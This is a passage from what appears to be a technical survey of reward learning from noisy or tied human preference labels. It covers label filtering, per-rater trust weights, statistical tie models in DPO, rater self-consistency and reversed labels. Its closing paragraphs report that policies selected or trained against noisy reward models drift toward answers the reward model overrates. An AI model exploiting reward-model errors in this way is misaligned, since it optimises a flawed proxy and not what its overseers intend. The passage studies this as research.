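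Discarding suspect labels works better than RIME alone if one knows where the errors fall. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker with similarity errors by training only on the pairs least likely to be mislabelled. This helped consistently when they also knew the mistake rate. When they didn't, keeping only the least suspect half still helped at mistake rates of 30% and 40%. Metcalf and colleagues' agents often did worse without the contested pairs, but the two results are compatible, because discarding close pairs makes up for the lost information only if their labels are wrong more often than random guesses would be.

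### A vision-language model as the rater

Li and colleagues also used real mistakes from a non-human rater, Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that takes images and text as input. It compared pairs of pictures and chose the one closer to the task's goal. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the other was to push a ball into a goal with a robot arm.

On the pole task, the smallest version was wrong 45.8% of the time, but the agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201 (the best returns are at or near zero). With the same share of random mistakes, the return was −2,237. The paper's examples suggest why. In one mislabelled pair, the pole leans left in one picture and right in the other at nearly the same angle, so either label teaches the agent almost the same thing about keeping the pole upright.

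The larger versions fit this pattern less well. The middle one was wrong 7.0% of the time and led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for random mistakes at the same rate. The largest was wrong 0.8% of the time and led to a return of −46, compared with −23 for random mistakes. Each result comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence about whether clustered errors are better or worse than random ones at low rates.

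On the ball task, the three versions were wrong between 30% and 46% of the time, and no agent learned to score. Random mistakes at the same rates also led to failure. In one example, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. It made this mistake on pictures that looked alike but differed greatly in return.

### Other ways to handle unreliable labels

RIME and the simpler filters rely on the assumption that wrong labels stand out from the rest. TREND, a 2025 algorithm, relies on a similar assumption. According to Li and colleagues, it trains three reward networks that select labels that look correct for one another, and it copes with up to 40% random mistakes. It needs demonstrations of the task. Li and colleagues could not test it on clustered errors because its code was not public.

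Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, judge the rater instead of the single label. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns one reward function for everybody and a trust weight α for each rater k:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(A) - R(B))\big)$$

The weight works like a rationality parameter for each rater, except that it can be negative. Suppose the fitted gap on some pairs is 2. For a rater who picks the better clip 90% of the time, the best weight is 1.1, since σ(2 × 1.1) is about 0.9. For a rater who guesses, it is 0, so the labels have no effect on the reward. For a rater who picks the worse clip 90% of the time, it is −1.1, which reverses that rater's labels. Someone who misreads the instructions and always marks the worse clip is then as useful as a careful rater. In practice, the program rescales the weights so that the largest has size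 1.

The method faces the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Reversing the sign of every reward and every weight changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the labels fit three honest raters and one backwards rater just as well as one honest rater and three backwards ones. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with zero reward everywhere and equal trust in every rater, so that the first update follows the majority.

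In synthetic tests, each mixture of raters was run 200 times. With three reliable raters and one who reversed preferences, the program found the right orientation every time, giving the reliable raters an average weight of about 0.84 and the reversed one about −0.84. Starting from large random rewards reduced its success with this group to 36% of runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it got the orientation wrong every time. In simulated robot tasks with three reliable raters and one reversed one, the method outperformed PEBBLE and RIME. RIME was at a disadvantage there because it cannot use the fact that the wrong labels come from one person.

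Giving each rater a single weight offers little protection against errors that cluster on close pairs, because it assumes that a rater is equally reliable on all kinds of pairs, apart from the usual effect of the gap. Suppose a rater is always right on half of their pairs, which have a gap of 3, and always wrong on the other half, which have a gap of 0.2. The best weight is about 1.1, the same as for the rater who was right 90% of the time, even though half of the labels are wrong. Mistakes on small gaps barely affect the weight, so the program keeps using the wrong labels. Comparing raters won't expose the problem either if they all misjudge the same close pairs.

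In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume instead that many conflicting labels reflect differences in what raters value, not mistakes. One rater may care about a steady gait and another about speed. Their model contains four reward functions and a small network that sets the weight of each function for each clip. They trained it on crowdsourced labels for fixed recordings of simulated robots. On six locomotion tasks, the average score was 84.3 with four reward functions and 77.4 with one. The gap was negligible when the labels came from 10 people and substantial when they came from 100, which supports the idea that differences between raters contributed to it. But the weights depend only on the clip, not on who judged it, so if two people apply opposite standards to the same pair, the model can only fit a compromise between them.

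The same experiments included a version of RIME adapted to fixed recordings. On the locomotion tasks, it averaged 67.3, while a comparable unfiltered model averaged 60.7. On five robot-arm tasks, it made almost no difference (62.5 against 62.7). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded informative close pairs on the robot-arm tasks, which is plausible, but they did not check which labels it removed.

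They then reversed a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the locomotion labels at random. The adapted RIME lost about 2.5 points for each extra 10%, compared with 3.4 for the model with four reward functions and 6.8 for the same model with one. RIME was the least sensitive to random errors, the kind it assumes, but its scores stayed 14 to 17 points below those of the model with four reward functions.

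## "No preference" as an answer: ties in Chatbot Arena and in reward learning

RIME handles wrong labels worst on pairs that a rater can hardly tell apart. A rater who is allowed to answer "no preference" doesn't have to guess on such pairs. People often give this answer when they compare chatbots, and programs that infer rewards handle it in quite different ways.

### Ties between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two language models, and vote for the better answer or call a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed pairs of models with at least 200 votes that weren't ties. In the median pair, ties made up 11.4% of the votes.

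For each pair of models, Lee calculated a margin, which is the winner's share of the decisive votes minus one half. Where the margin was 0.1 or less, the median tie rate rose to 21.1%. This figure is rough because the main analysis has only six such pairs, but across all pairs the tie rate and the margin had a correlation of −0.575. Ties are therefore more common between closely matched models, although about four in five votes on those pairs still had a winner. Two models of equal overall quality can still give very different answers to the same question.

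Dropping ties makes the models look further apart than they are. Suppose 458 of 1,000 votes favour model A, 331 favour model B and 211 are ties. With the ties dropped, A wins 58% of the votes, but people preferred it in only 46% of the comparisons. If each tie counts as half a vote for each model, A's share is about 56%.

Lee recalculated the margins in this way. At the 10th percentile, the margin fell from 0.133 without ties to 0.105 with half votes. By the paper's figures, the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting such a difference rose from 186 to 300. (The paper's own formula gives about 149 and 239, but the proportional increase is the same.)

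That increase comes largely from the formula, which treats every vote as a full win or loss. If a share t of the votes are ties, counting them as half votes shrinks the margin by a factor of 1 − t, but it also shrinks the variance of a vote by nearly the same factor, so a study needs about the same total number of votes whether it drops ties or splits them. Dropping ties therefore does little harm to a test of which model is better, but more to an estimate of how much better it is. That estimate matters in reward learning because a reward function must represent the size of the difference as well as its direction.

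### What a tie can mean

Two answers may be equally good, in which case their rewards should both be high and nearly equal. A comparison gives information only about the difference between the two rewards, so the program has to learn that both are high from other pairs, in which these answers beat worse ones.

Two tied responses may be equally bad, like two computer programs that both crash. The gap between their rewards should then be close to zero, but both rewards should be low. BigCodeArena, a similar website for comparing code, offers "Tie" and "Both Bad" as separate votes, but storing both as (0.5, 0.5) loses the distinction. "Both Bad" could instead count as a loss for each program against an imaginary acceptable answer. Even then, the vote may hide a real difference, because a rater may reject both a program with one missing bracket and a program in which nothing works, although the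 first is much easier to repair.

If a rater declares a tie because the answers are too similar to tell apart, the gap between their rewards is small but not necessarily zero, so the tie gives only an upper limit on the gap.

Finally, the answers may be good in different ways. For example, one may be accurate but curt, and the other friendly but vague. The rater may have no settled view of how much friendliness makes up for a given loss of accuracy. A fitted reward gap of zero sets that trade-off anyway, and the agent will apply it to other answers too.

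Most statistical models of ties assume that the tied items are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that these models grew out of contests in which ties were a minority of outcomes and occurred between well-matched players. In the paper's own data, most comparisons have no winner, which can mean either that the two items are similar or that neither stood out.

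### Luce's threshold

In 1956, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce explained indifference by the limits of what people can perceive. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so that the last has five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them. The same drinker may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Indifference is therefore not transitive, since it can hold between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C.

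In Luce's account, a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and answers A, B and C have values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The rater calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, because each gap is 0.6. The gap between A and C is 1.2, so the rater prefers A to C. The rater has made no mistakes, but these three judgments would contradict each other if a tie meant equal value.

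The threshold account does rule out some patterns of judgments, which helps to identify answers that are good in different ways. Suppose a rater prefers a third draft to the second and the second to the first. Each gap is more than 1, so the third draft is more than 2 above the first, and no other answer can be within 1 of both. If the rater still calls a tie between a friendly but vague answer and each of the three drafts, limited perception can't be the reason. The rater probably can't weigh friendliness against the accuracy that improves from draft to draft.

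### Dropping a tie or splitting it

If A is preferred to C, but A ties with B and B ties with C, a program could drop the two ties and keep only the preference for A over C. The remaining data would not constrain B's reward, so the fit could place it above A's, below C's, or between them.

The program could instead give each tie the label (0.5, 0.5). If g is the fitted gap and σ the logistic function, the loss for that label and its slope are

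$$L(g) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-g), \qquad L'(g) = \sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The slope is zero only when g is zero. At the true gap of 0.6 between A and B, it is 0.15, so training on this pair alone moves the fitted gap from 0.6 to 0. The label treats the two answers as equal, although a tie means only that the gap is less than 1.

Other labels can correct this. If the three pairs come up equally often, the fit is the same as for a rater who guesses on the two close pairs. The preference for A over C keeps the answers apart, and B is correctly placed halfway between A and C. Each half label is slightly wrong by itself, but together they determine B's position, which would be undetermined if they were dropped.

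### Models that give ties a probability

Statisticians have modeled ties in comparisons since at least 1960, when Glenn and David added a threshold to an older comparison model. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967, and Davidson used a different method in 1970. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models and use them to train language models.

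Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences. In their model, the rater perceives the gap with some random noise and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-g-\alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g-\alpha) - \sigma(-g-\alpha)$$

With a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.6, the rater prefers A with probability σ(−0.4), or 40%, and B with probability σ(−1.6), or 17%. The remaining 43% are ties. Luce's rater would always call this pair a tie, but here noise sometimes pushes the perceived gap past the threshold.

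Davidson wanted to preserve a property of the Bradley–Terry model, namely that A wins e^g times as often as B. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + 1 + 2\nu e^{g/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{g/2}}{e^{g} + 1 + 2\nu e^{g/2}}$$

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, equal options tie half the time. If A is ahead by 0.6, A wins 33% of the time, B wins 18%, and 49% of comparisons are ties. Both models become the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when their extra parameter is zero.

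In either model, a single tie still pulls the fitted gap towards zero, because equal options are the most likely to tie. The correction comes from the decisive answers. At a fitted gap of 0.6, a win for A raises the gap with a log-likelihood gradient of 0.35 under Bradley–Terry, but 0.60 under Rao–Kupper with a threshold of 1, because a win is stronger evidence of a large gap if the rater could have called a tie.

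Suppose many raters judge the same pair and all follow the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1. The three treatments then give these fitted gaps:

| Treatment of ties | True gap 0.6 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.87 | 2.74 | 4.96 |
| Label them (0.5, 0.5) | 0.48 | 1.67 | 3.58 |
| Use the Rao–Kupper model | 0.60 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the gaps between rewards, as it does in Chatbot Arena, while counting each tie as half a win for each option shrinks them. Both methods keep every pair in the right order, but they change small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, which distorts the trade-offs between small and large rewards.

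If the raters follow Davidson's model instead, dropping ties only loses data. The decisive answers still favour A by a ratio of e^g, so the fit recovers the true gap. Half labels do almost as little harm. At ν = 1 they halve every gap exactly, which only changes the units of reward. Whether a treatment of ties distorts the reward therefore depends on how raters decide to call a tie.

### Near-equal answers in language-model training

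Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. An answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Developers often keep only clear comparisons for this kind of training. Llama 3's developers, for example, discarded pairs of similar answers.

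Chen and colleagues tested what happens when near-equal pairs stay in the training data. For translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a near-equal pair. For summaries, they used an initial DPO model to identify the near-equal pairs.

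Plain DPO can't accept ties, so each near-equal pair was assigned a winner. For translations, this was the version with the slightly higher score. Adding these pairs to the clear ones made plain DPO worse on all three test sets. Two modified versions of DPO, based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, received the same pairs labelled as ties. They did about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and changed the original model less.

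The fitted reward gaps on new Chinese–English translations show what the ties did. These are averages with standard deviations, at the setting with the weakest pull towards the original model:

| Training | Clear pairs | Near-equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, both kinds of pair | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, both kinds | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
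| Davidson, both kinds | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The average of 0.7 in the top row is misleading because plain DPO trained on clear pairs usually strongly favoured one of two near-equal translations. It favoured the better and the worse one about equally often, so the average came out close to zero. Dropping ties causes this problem because the training data then contains no examples of two answers that deserve the same reward. The Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 72% of near-equal pairs as ties, compared with 33% for the model trained only on clear pairs. But the Rao–Kupper version was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87%.

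The experiment is good evidence that picking a winner in near-equal pairs can hurt DPO. It is weaker evidence for the two statistical models, because Chen and colleagues did not compare them with the simple label (0.5, 0.5). They also chose the tie parameters by assuming that equal options tie half the time. Including ties helped keep the trained model close to the original, but did not make its translations or summaries better than those of a model trained with plain DPO on clear pairs.

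Separate reward models have used the same idea. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a Bradley–Terry model with ties, but lacked human-labelled ties to test it on. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies a similar loss to people's comparisons of generated videos, because the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos very different rewards. Its tie parameter is 5, which corresponds to a threshold of ln 5 (about 1.6) in the Rao–Kupper model. At that threshold, the model predicts that two equally good videos will tie 67% of the time.

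### Making an indifferent rater choose

Many labelling tasks offer no tie option, so the labels depend on how an indifferent person picks a winner. If the person in effect flips a coin, then with enough answers per pair the average label is (0.5, 0.5), and the fit is the same as with half labels.

With few answers per pair, chance can create an apparent preference. If ten indifferent raters choose at random, the vote is 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a vote implies a reward gap of at least 0.85.

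Indifferent raters may also choose by habit. Suppose that when nothing else separates two chatbot answers, raters choose the longer one 70% of the time. The rewards inferred from their labels will then favour longer answers, and collecting more labels won't shrink the gap. Showing the answers in random order cancels a habit of choosing the one on the left, but not a habit of choosing the longer one. A tie option would at least let these raters avoid expressing a preference they don't have.

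Forced choice can still reveal differences that ties hide. Suppose again that the gap between answers A and B is 0.6 and the threshold is 1. Luce's rater always calls a tie, and from a hundred such ties we can infer only that the gap is below 1. If the same rater has to choose and follows the Bradley–Terry model, they pick A about 65 times in a hundred, and we can estimate the gap fairly well from those choices. Removing the tie option therefore helps if raters then choose by a faint but relevant impression, but does harm if they choose by length or position.

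### Why the size of the effect varies

Two experiments from 2026 tested different things, and their results seem to conflict on how much ties matter. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, found no consistent effect of including ties. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, found that accuracy fell steadily as ties became more common.

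RENEW doesn't infer a reward. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, from comparisons of which predicted outcome is more realistic. The network's log-probability for an outcome takes the place of the return in the Bradley–Terry formula. A scripted teacher preferred the prediction closer to the truth and called a tie only when both had exactly the same error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues either dropped these ties or labelled them (0.5, 0.5), with 10,000 labels and five runs per condition. The table gives the final prediction error with 95% confidence intervals, so lower is better:

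| Task | Choice of pairs | Ties dropped | Ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| | Uncertain | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding puzzle | Random | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| | Uncertain | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban | Random | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| | Uncertain | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, including ties lowered the error by a quarter when the program chose pairs at random. The intervals overlap, however, and including ties raised the error when the program chose uncertain pairs.

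The kind of tie probably explains much of this result. Both predictions in a pair start from the same situation and action. If they are identical, the network always gives them the same probability, so the fitted gap is zero and the half label has no effect. If they are different but equally wrong, the half label pushes their probabilities together but does nothing to lower them, although both should be close to zero. The network could therefore learn little from RENEW's ties, so the experiment is a poor guide to ties between good answers or similar robot clips.

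Grillo and Zappalà worked on decision aids, which help people rank options that differ on several criteria. In each session, a simulated person ranked three options and placed blank cards between them to show how large the differences were. The program then inferred the value of each criterion. In the test with ties, the simulated person placed two options on the same level if their true values, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than a set amount.

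Grillo and Zappalà raised that amount from 0 to 0.10 and measured how often the inferred ranking put an option in its true position. For one of their two algorithms, the score fell from 0.418 to 0.335, and for the other from 0.354 to 0.285. They conclude that ties do no meaningful damage. A loss of about a fifth is moderate, but hardly negligible. (They report that 37% of sessions then contained a tie and that the average number of levels fell from 3 to 2.03. Both can't be right, since ties in 37% of sessions could lower the average only to 2.26.)

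Their algorithms merge tied options and learn only from the remaining differences, so they lose one observation for each merged option. The experiment therefore measured what a program loses when a person stops making fine distinctions that are mostly correct. RENEW started with data that already contained ties and tested only whether to keep them.

In B-Pref, by contrast, ties sometimes led to better results than correct choices, as on Quadruped. The type of model may explain the difference. In the ties test, Grillo and Zappalà's value function had nine weights across three criteria, so a correct choice between two close options could only adjust the weight of something relevant. Such choices are useful to a simple model, but can mislead a neural network that has few labels and many irrelevant features to fit.

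Programs produced the ties in all these comparisons, and nearly all of those ties marked equal or almost equal scores. People will also call ties between answers that are good in different ways, and no treatment based on a single reward is quite right for those. The crowd that judged simulated walkers called some ties, but Metcalf and colleagues compared the crowd's labels with an oracle's instead of training on the same votes with and without ties.

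The effect of dropping ties also depends on how common they are. When nine pairs in ten have a winner, those pairs can determine most of the reward function on their own. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where most clips contain no points, dropping ties would discard most of the labels, including the evidence that standing on one harmless ledge is worth no more than standing on another.

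## Raters of chatbot answers who are asked the same question twice

A rater who must choose between two equally good answers may choose differently a week later. Allowing ties avoids some of these guesses, but raters also change their minds about answers they called clearly better. Asking the same question again is the simplest way to find out how often this happens.

### Ten people, three days later

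*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. The study is about whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history. A language model answered each query twice, once with the participant's personal details and once without. The participant compared the two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Another language model had selected pairs that differed substantially, so near-identical answers should have been rare.

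Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The study counted an agreement if they preferred the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed. The counts imply these 95% confidence intervals:

| First answer | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
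| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 75 judgments were independent, when only ten people made them. One participant who changed their answers unusually often could shift the overall rate by about five points.

Raters repeated strong preferences 15 percentage points more often than slight ones, but the interval for this difference runs from about −7 to +37 points, so the data are consistent with a large advantage for strong preferences or none. A study would need roughly 150 repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and about 330 repeats to measure how often raters repeat their preferences overall to within five points. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821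 judgments.

Some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. Raters picked a winner in all 75 first judgments, but they could also choose a tie, and 18% of all judgments in the study were ties. If ties were equally common on the repeats, they would account for 13 or 14 of the mismatches, leaving 10 or 11 reversals.

Similarity ratings may be steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators repeated 24 ratings on each of three five-point scales. They gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point. Matching a score exactly on a five-point scale is harder than preferring the same side twice. But 24 repeats are an even smaller sample, and judging how alike two answers are is a different task from judging which is better.

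### What 68% agreement implies

Suppose a rater has a usual answer for each pair and gives it with probability p every time. Two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one, so the agreement rate a is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 68% implies that the rater gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.8, because they would then give that answer twice with probability 0.64 and the other answer twice with probability 0.04. The interval of 57–77% for agreement corresponds to values of p from about 0.68 to 0.87.

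The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, and that nobody's usual answer changed over the three days. If participants remembered their first choices, the estimate of p is too high. If 18% of the repeats were ties, agreement on the rest was about 83%, which gives a p of about 0.91.

It also assumes that p is the same for every rater and every pair. Suppose instead that raters always gave the same answer on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%. Their two answers would still agree on 68% of pairs (all of the first group and half of the second), but the average of p would be only 0.68. Other mixtures give averages between 0.68 and 0.8. Asking a third time would not distinguish the coin-tossing case from a constant p of 0.8, because all three answers would agree on 52% of pairs in both. With a fourth answer,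 all four would agree on 41% of pairs if p is always 0.8 and 44% in the coin-tossing case.

A rater's inconsistency also limits how well any reward model can predict their labels. A model that always predicted the rater's usual answer would be right with probability p. For strong preferences, 73.9% agreement implies an average p between 0.74 and 0.85. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, so it could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the best possible score.

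Random changes of mind also increase the number of labels a study needs. If p is 0.8 throughout, researchers measuring a weak overall preference for shorter answers need about 2.8 times as many labels as they would from people who never change their minds. This factor is approximately 1/(2a − 1).

### Inconsistent scores for similar items

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record preferences at all. They reanalysed two datasets of scores on 100-point scales. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM, while 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were in PluriHarms. Because people in both datasets gave scores instead of choosing between two answers, a change in their scores may not mean a change in preference. Someone whose scores all drop by 20 points on a bad day still puts the answers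 in the same order.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items among those each rater had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

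These rates are a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and answer. The others differed in at least one, usually the answer, and different answers may deserve different scores. The PRISM figures also conflict with each other. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55% instead of 20%.

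The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of requests. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one request more harmful. For two requests about school records, the average scores differed by 23 points in the expected direction, yet the headline inconsistency rate includes any difference of 15 points or more.

Their more careful analysis separates these cases. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, the milder request scored more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9% of ratings. Together, these ratings make up 11.6% of the observations.

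Raters' consistency varied widely by topic. Only 5% of raters gave very different scores to two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% for two questions about security research and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. But the average scores for those requests were 80 and 65, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them.

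### Does filtering raters remove noise or opinions?

To compare raters across topics, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy, and the analysis used only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, the ratio is

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

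The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary in random sets of the same number of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But suppose someone scores five privacy requests 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 because they range from harmless to dangerous. If this person's scores vary as much in general, the ratio is about 1, even if they would repeat every score exactly next week. Someone who gives every privacy request 100 has a ratio of 0. The ratio therefore measures how evenly a rater scores a theme, not how reliably they repeat a judgment.

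Themes accounted for about half of the variation in this ratio and individual raters for about a tenth. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so recruiters couldn't use them to exclude inconsistent raters in advance. Themes may account for so much partly because some contain a wider range of requests than others.

Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and keeping only the more consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only low-ratio raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 requests, and panels of only high-ratio raters did so on 11.

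Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm judgments towards leniency. However, a rater who finds a whole theme dangerous tends to get a low ratio, because scores bunched near 100 have little room to vary. Filtering raters by this ratio could therefore select strict raters instead of reliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

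A direct repeat test would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each rater's items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget in their example. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who truly agrees with themselves 80% of the time would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the test could identify very erratic raters but not rank the others.

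### Preferences made up on the spot

The larger argument in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper comes from survey research. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with the answers they had given months earlier. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also construct a preference from whatever stands out at the time. For example, they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

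Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

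Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases can't show how common such changes are. The classification is also partly circular, because a changed score counts as a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. It's therefore unsurprising that every case with generic content ended up in that category.

Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences by misreporting their choices to them. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After each of four comparisons, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected in only 9% of these 200 trials, and some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected answer.

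The 9% probably understates how often participants noticed the switch, because only explicit objections counted and nine participants who never objected later described the switch in a questionnaire. The rejected answer was also shown alone, so some of the failure to notice may be due to poor memory for unfamiliar text. An ordinary labelling program would still have stored the original choice. The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose differently a second time.

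Noisy answers can still have a stable average, which is the strongest reply to the worry about made-up answers. Someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions gets a fitted reward gap of about 1.1, which fairly describes a weak preference. Random answers average out to a gap of zero, as they should. With enough raters and similar pairs, random answers make labelling more expensive but don't bias the reward.

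Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference of this kind can be reasonable, but they object that an average doesn't separate people with no preference from people whose preference varies with the context. That distinction matters more for understanding the raters than for fitting a reward, since a reward gap near zero between the two answers fits both groups if their choices are evenly split.

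Their more serious objection is that answers can depend on features the reward model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of presentation. If a word like "alarms" makes most people rate a request as more harmful, asking more people confirms the word's effect. Repeating the question with the same wording won't reveal the problem either, because the word affects both answers in the same way. A rater can therefore have high self-agreement while consistently applying a misguided standard.

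### Reversed labels in language-model training

Random reversals weaken the signal in the labels but don't change its direction. Reversing a share s of the labels multiplies a slight preference for one answer by 1 − 2s, so 80% of the signal remains with 10% of labels reversed, and half remains with 25% reversed. Wu's small reward model lost half its margin at somewhat under 25%, and the larger one at somewhat over 25%. Even with 30% of labels reversed, the small model ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly.

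Measuring a reward model's accuracy on pairs can miss harm to the answers it later selects. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best answer from progressively larger groups. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. By those scores, choosing from a larger group helped less as more training labels were reversed, and it didn't help at all when half were reversed. But every reward model, including the one trained with half its labels reversed, gave its own choices higher scores as the groups grew.

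Selecting the best of 64 answers favours any answer that the reward model overrates, so a few large mistakes can matter more than average accuracy. Wu also found that reversing labels made the small reward model rely more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. This experiment selected answers without training a language model on the rewards, and its judge was trained on the original human labels, which also contain mistakes.

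Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed 10–30% of labels before training a language model with DPO, and the model's quality also fell steadily as that share grew.

*When Human Preferences Flip* measured how well a trained language model distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones and how often its answers beat those of the model before preference training. The chance that a preference was reversed varied from pair to pair. As reversals became more common, DPO and a related method, SimPO, deteriorated fastest, while methods designed for noisy labels were less affected.

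*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning on separate reward models. The language model trained on a clean reward model had a 74.3% win rate on helpfulness prompts, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on a noisy reward model. In a related simulation, answer quality under the noisy reward model declined late in training and the language model moved further from its starting point, as one would expect if it was learning to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

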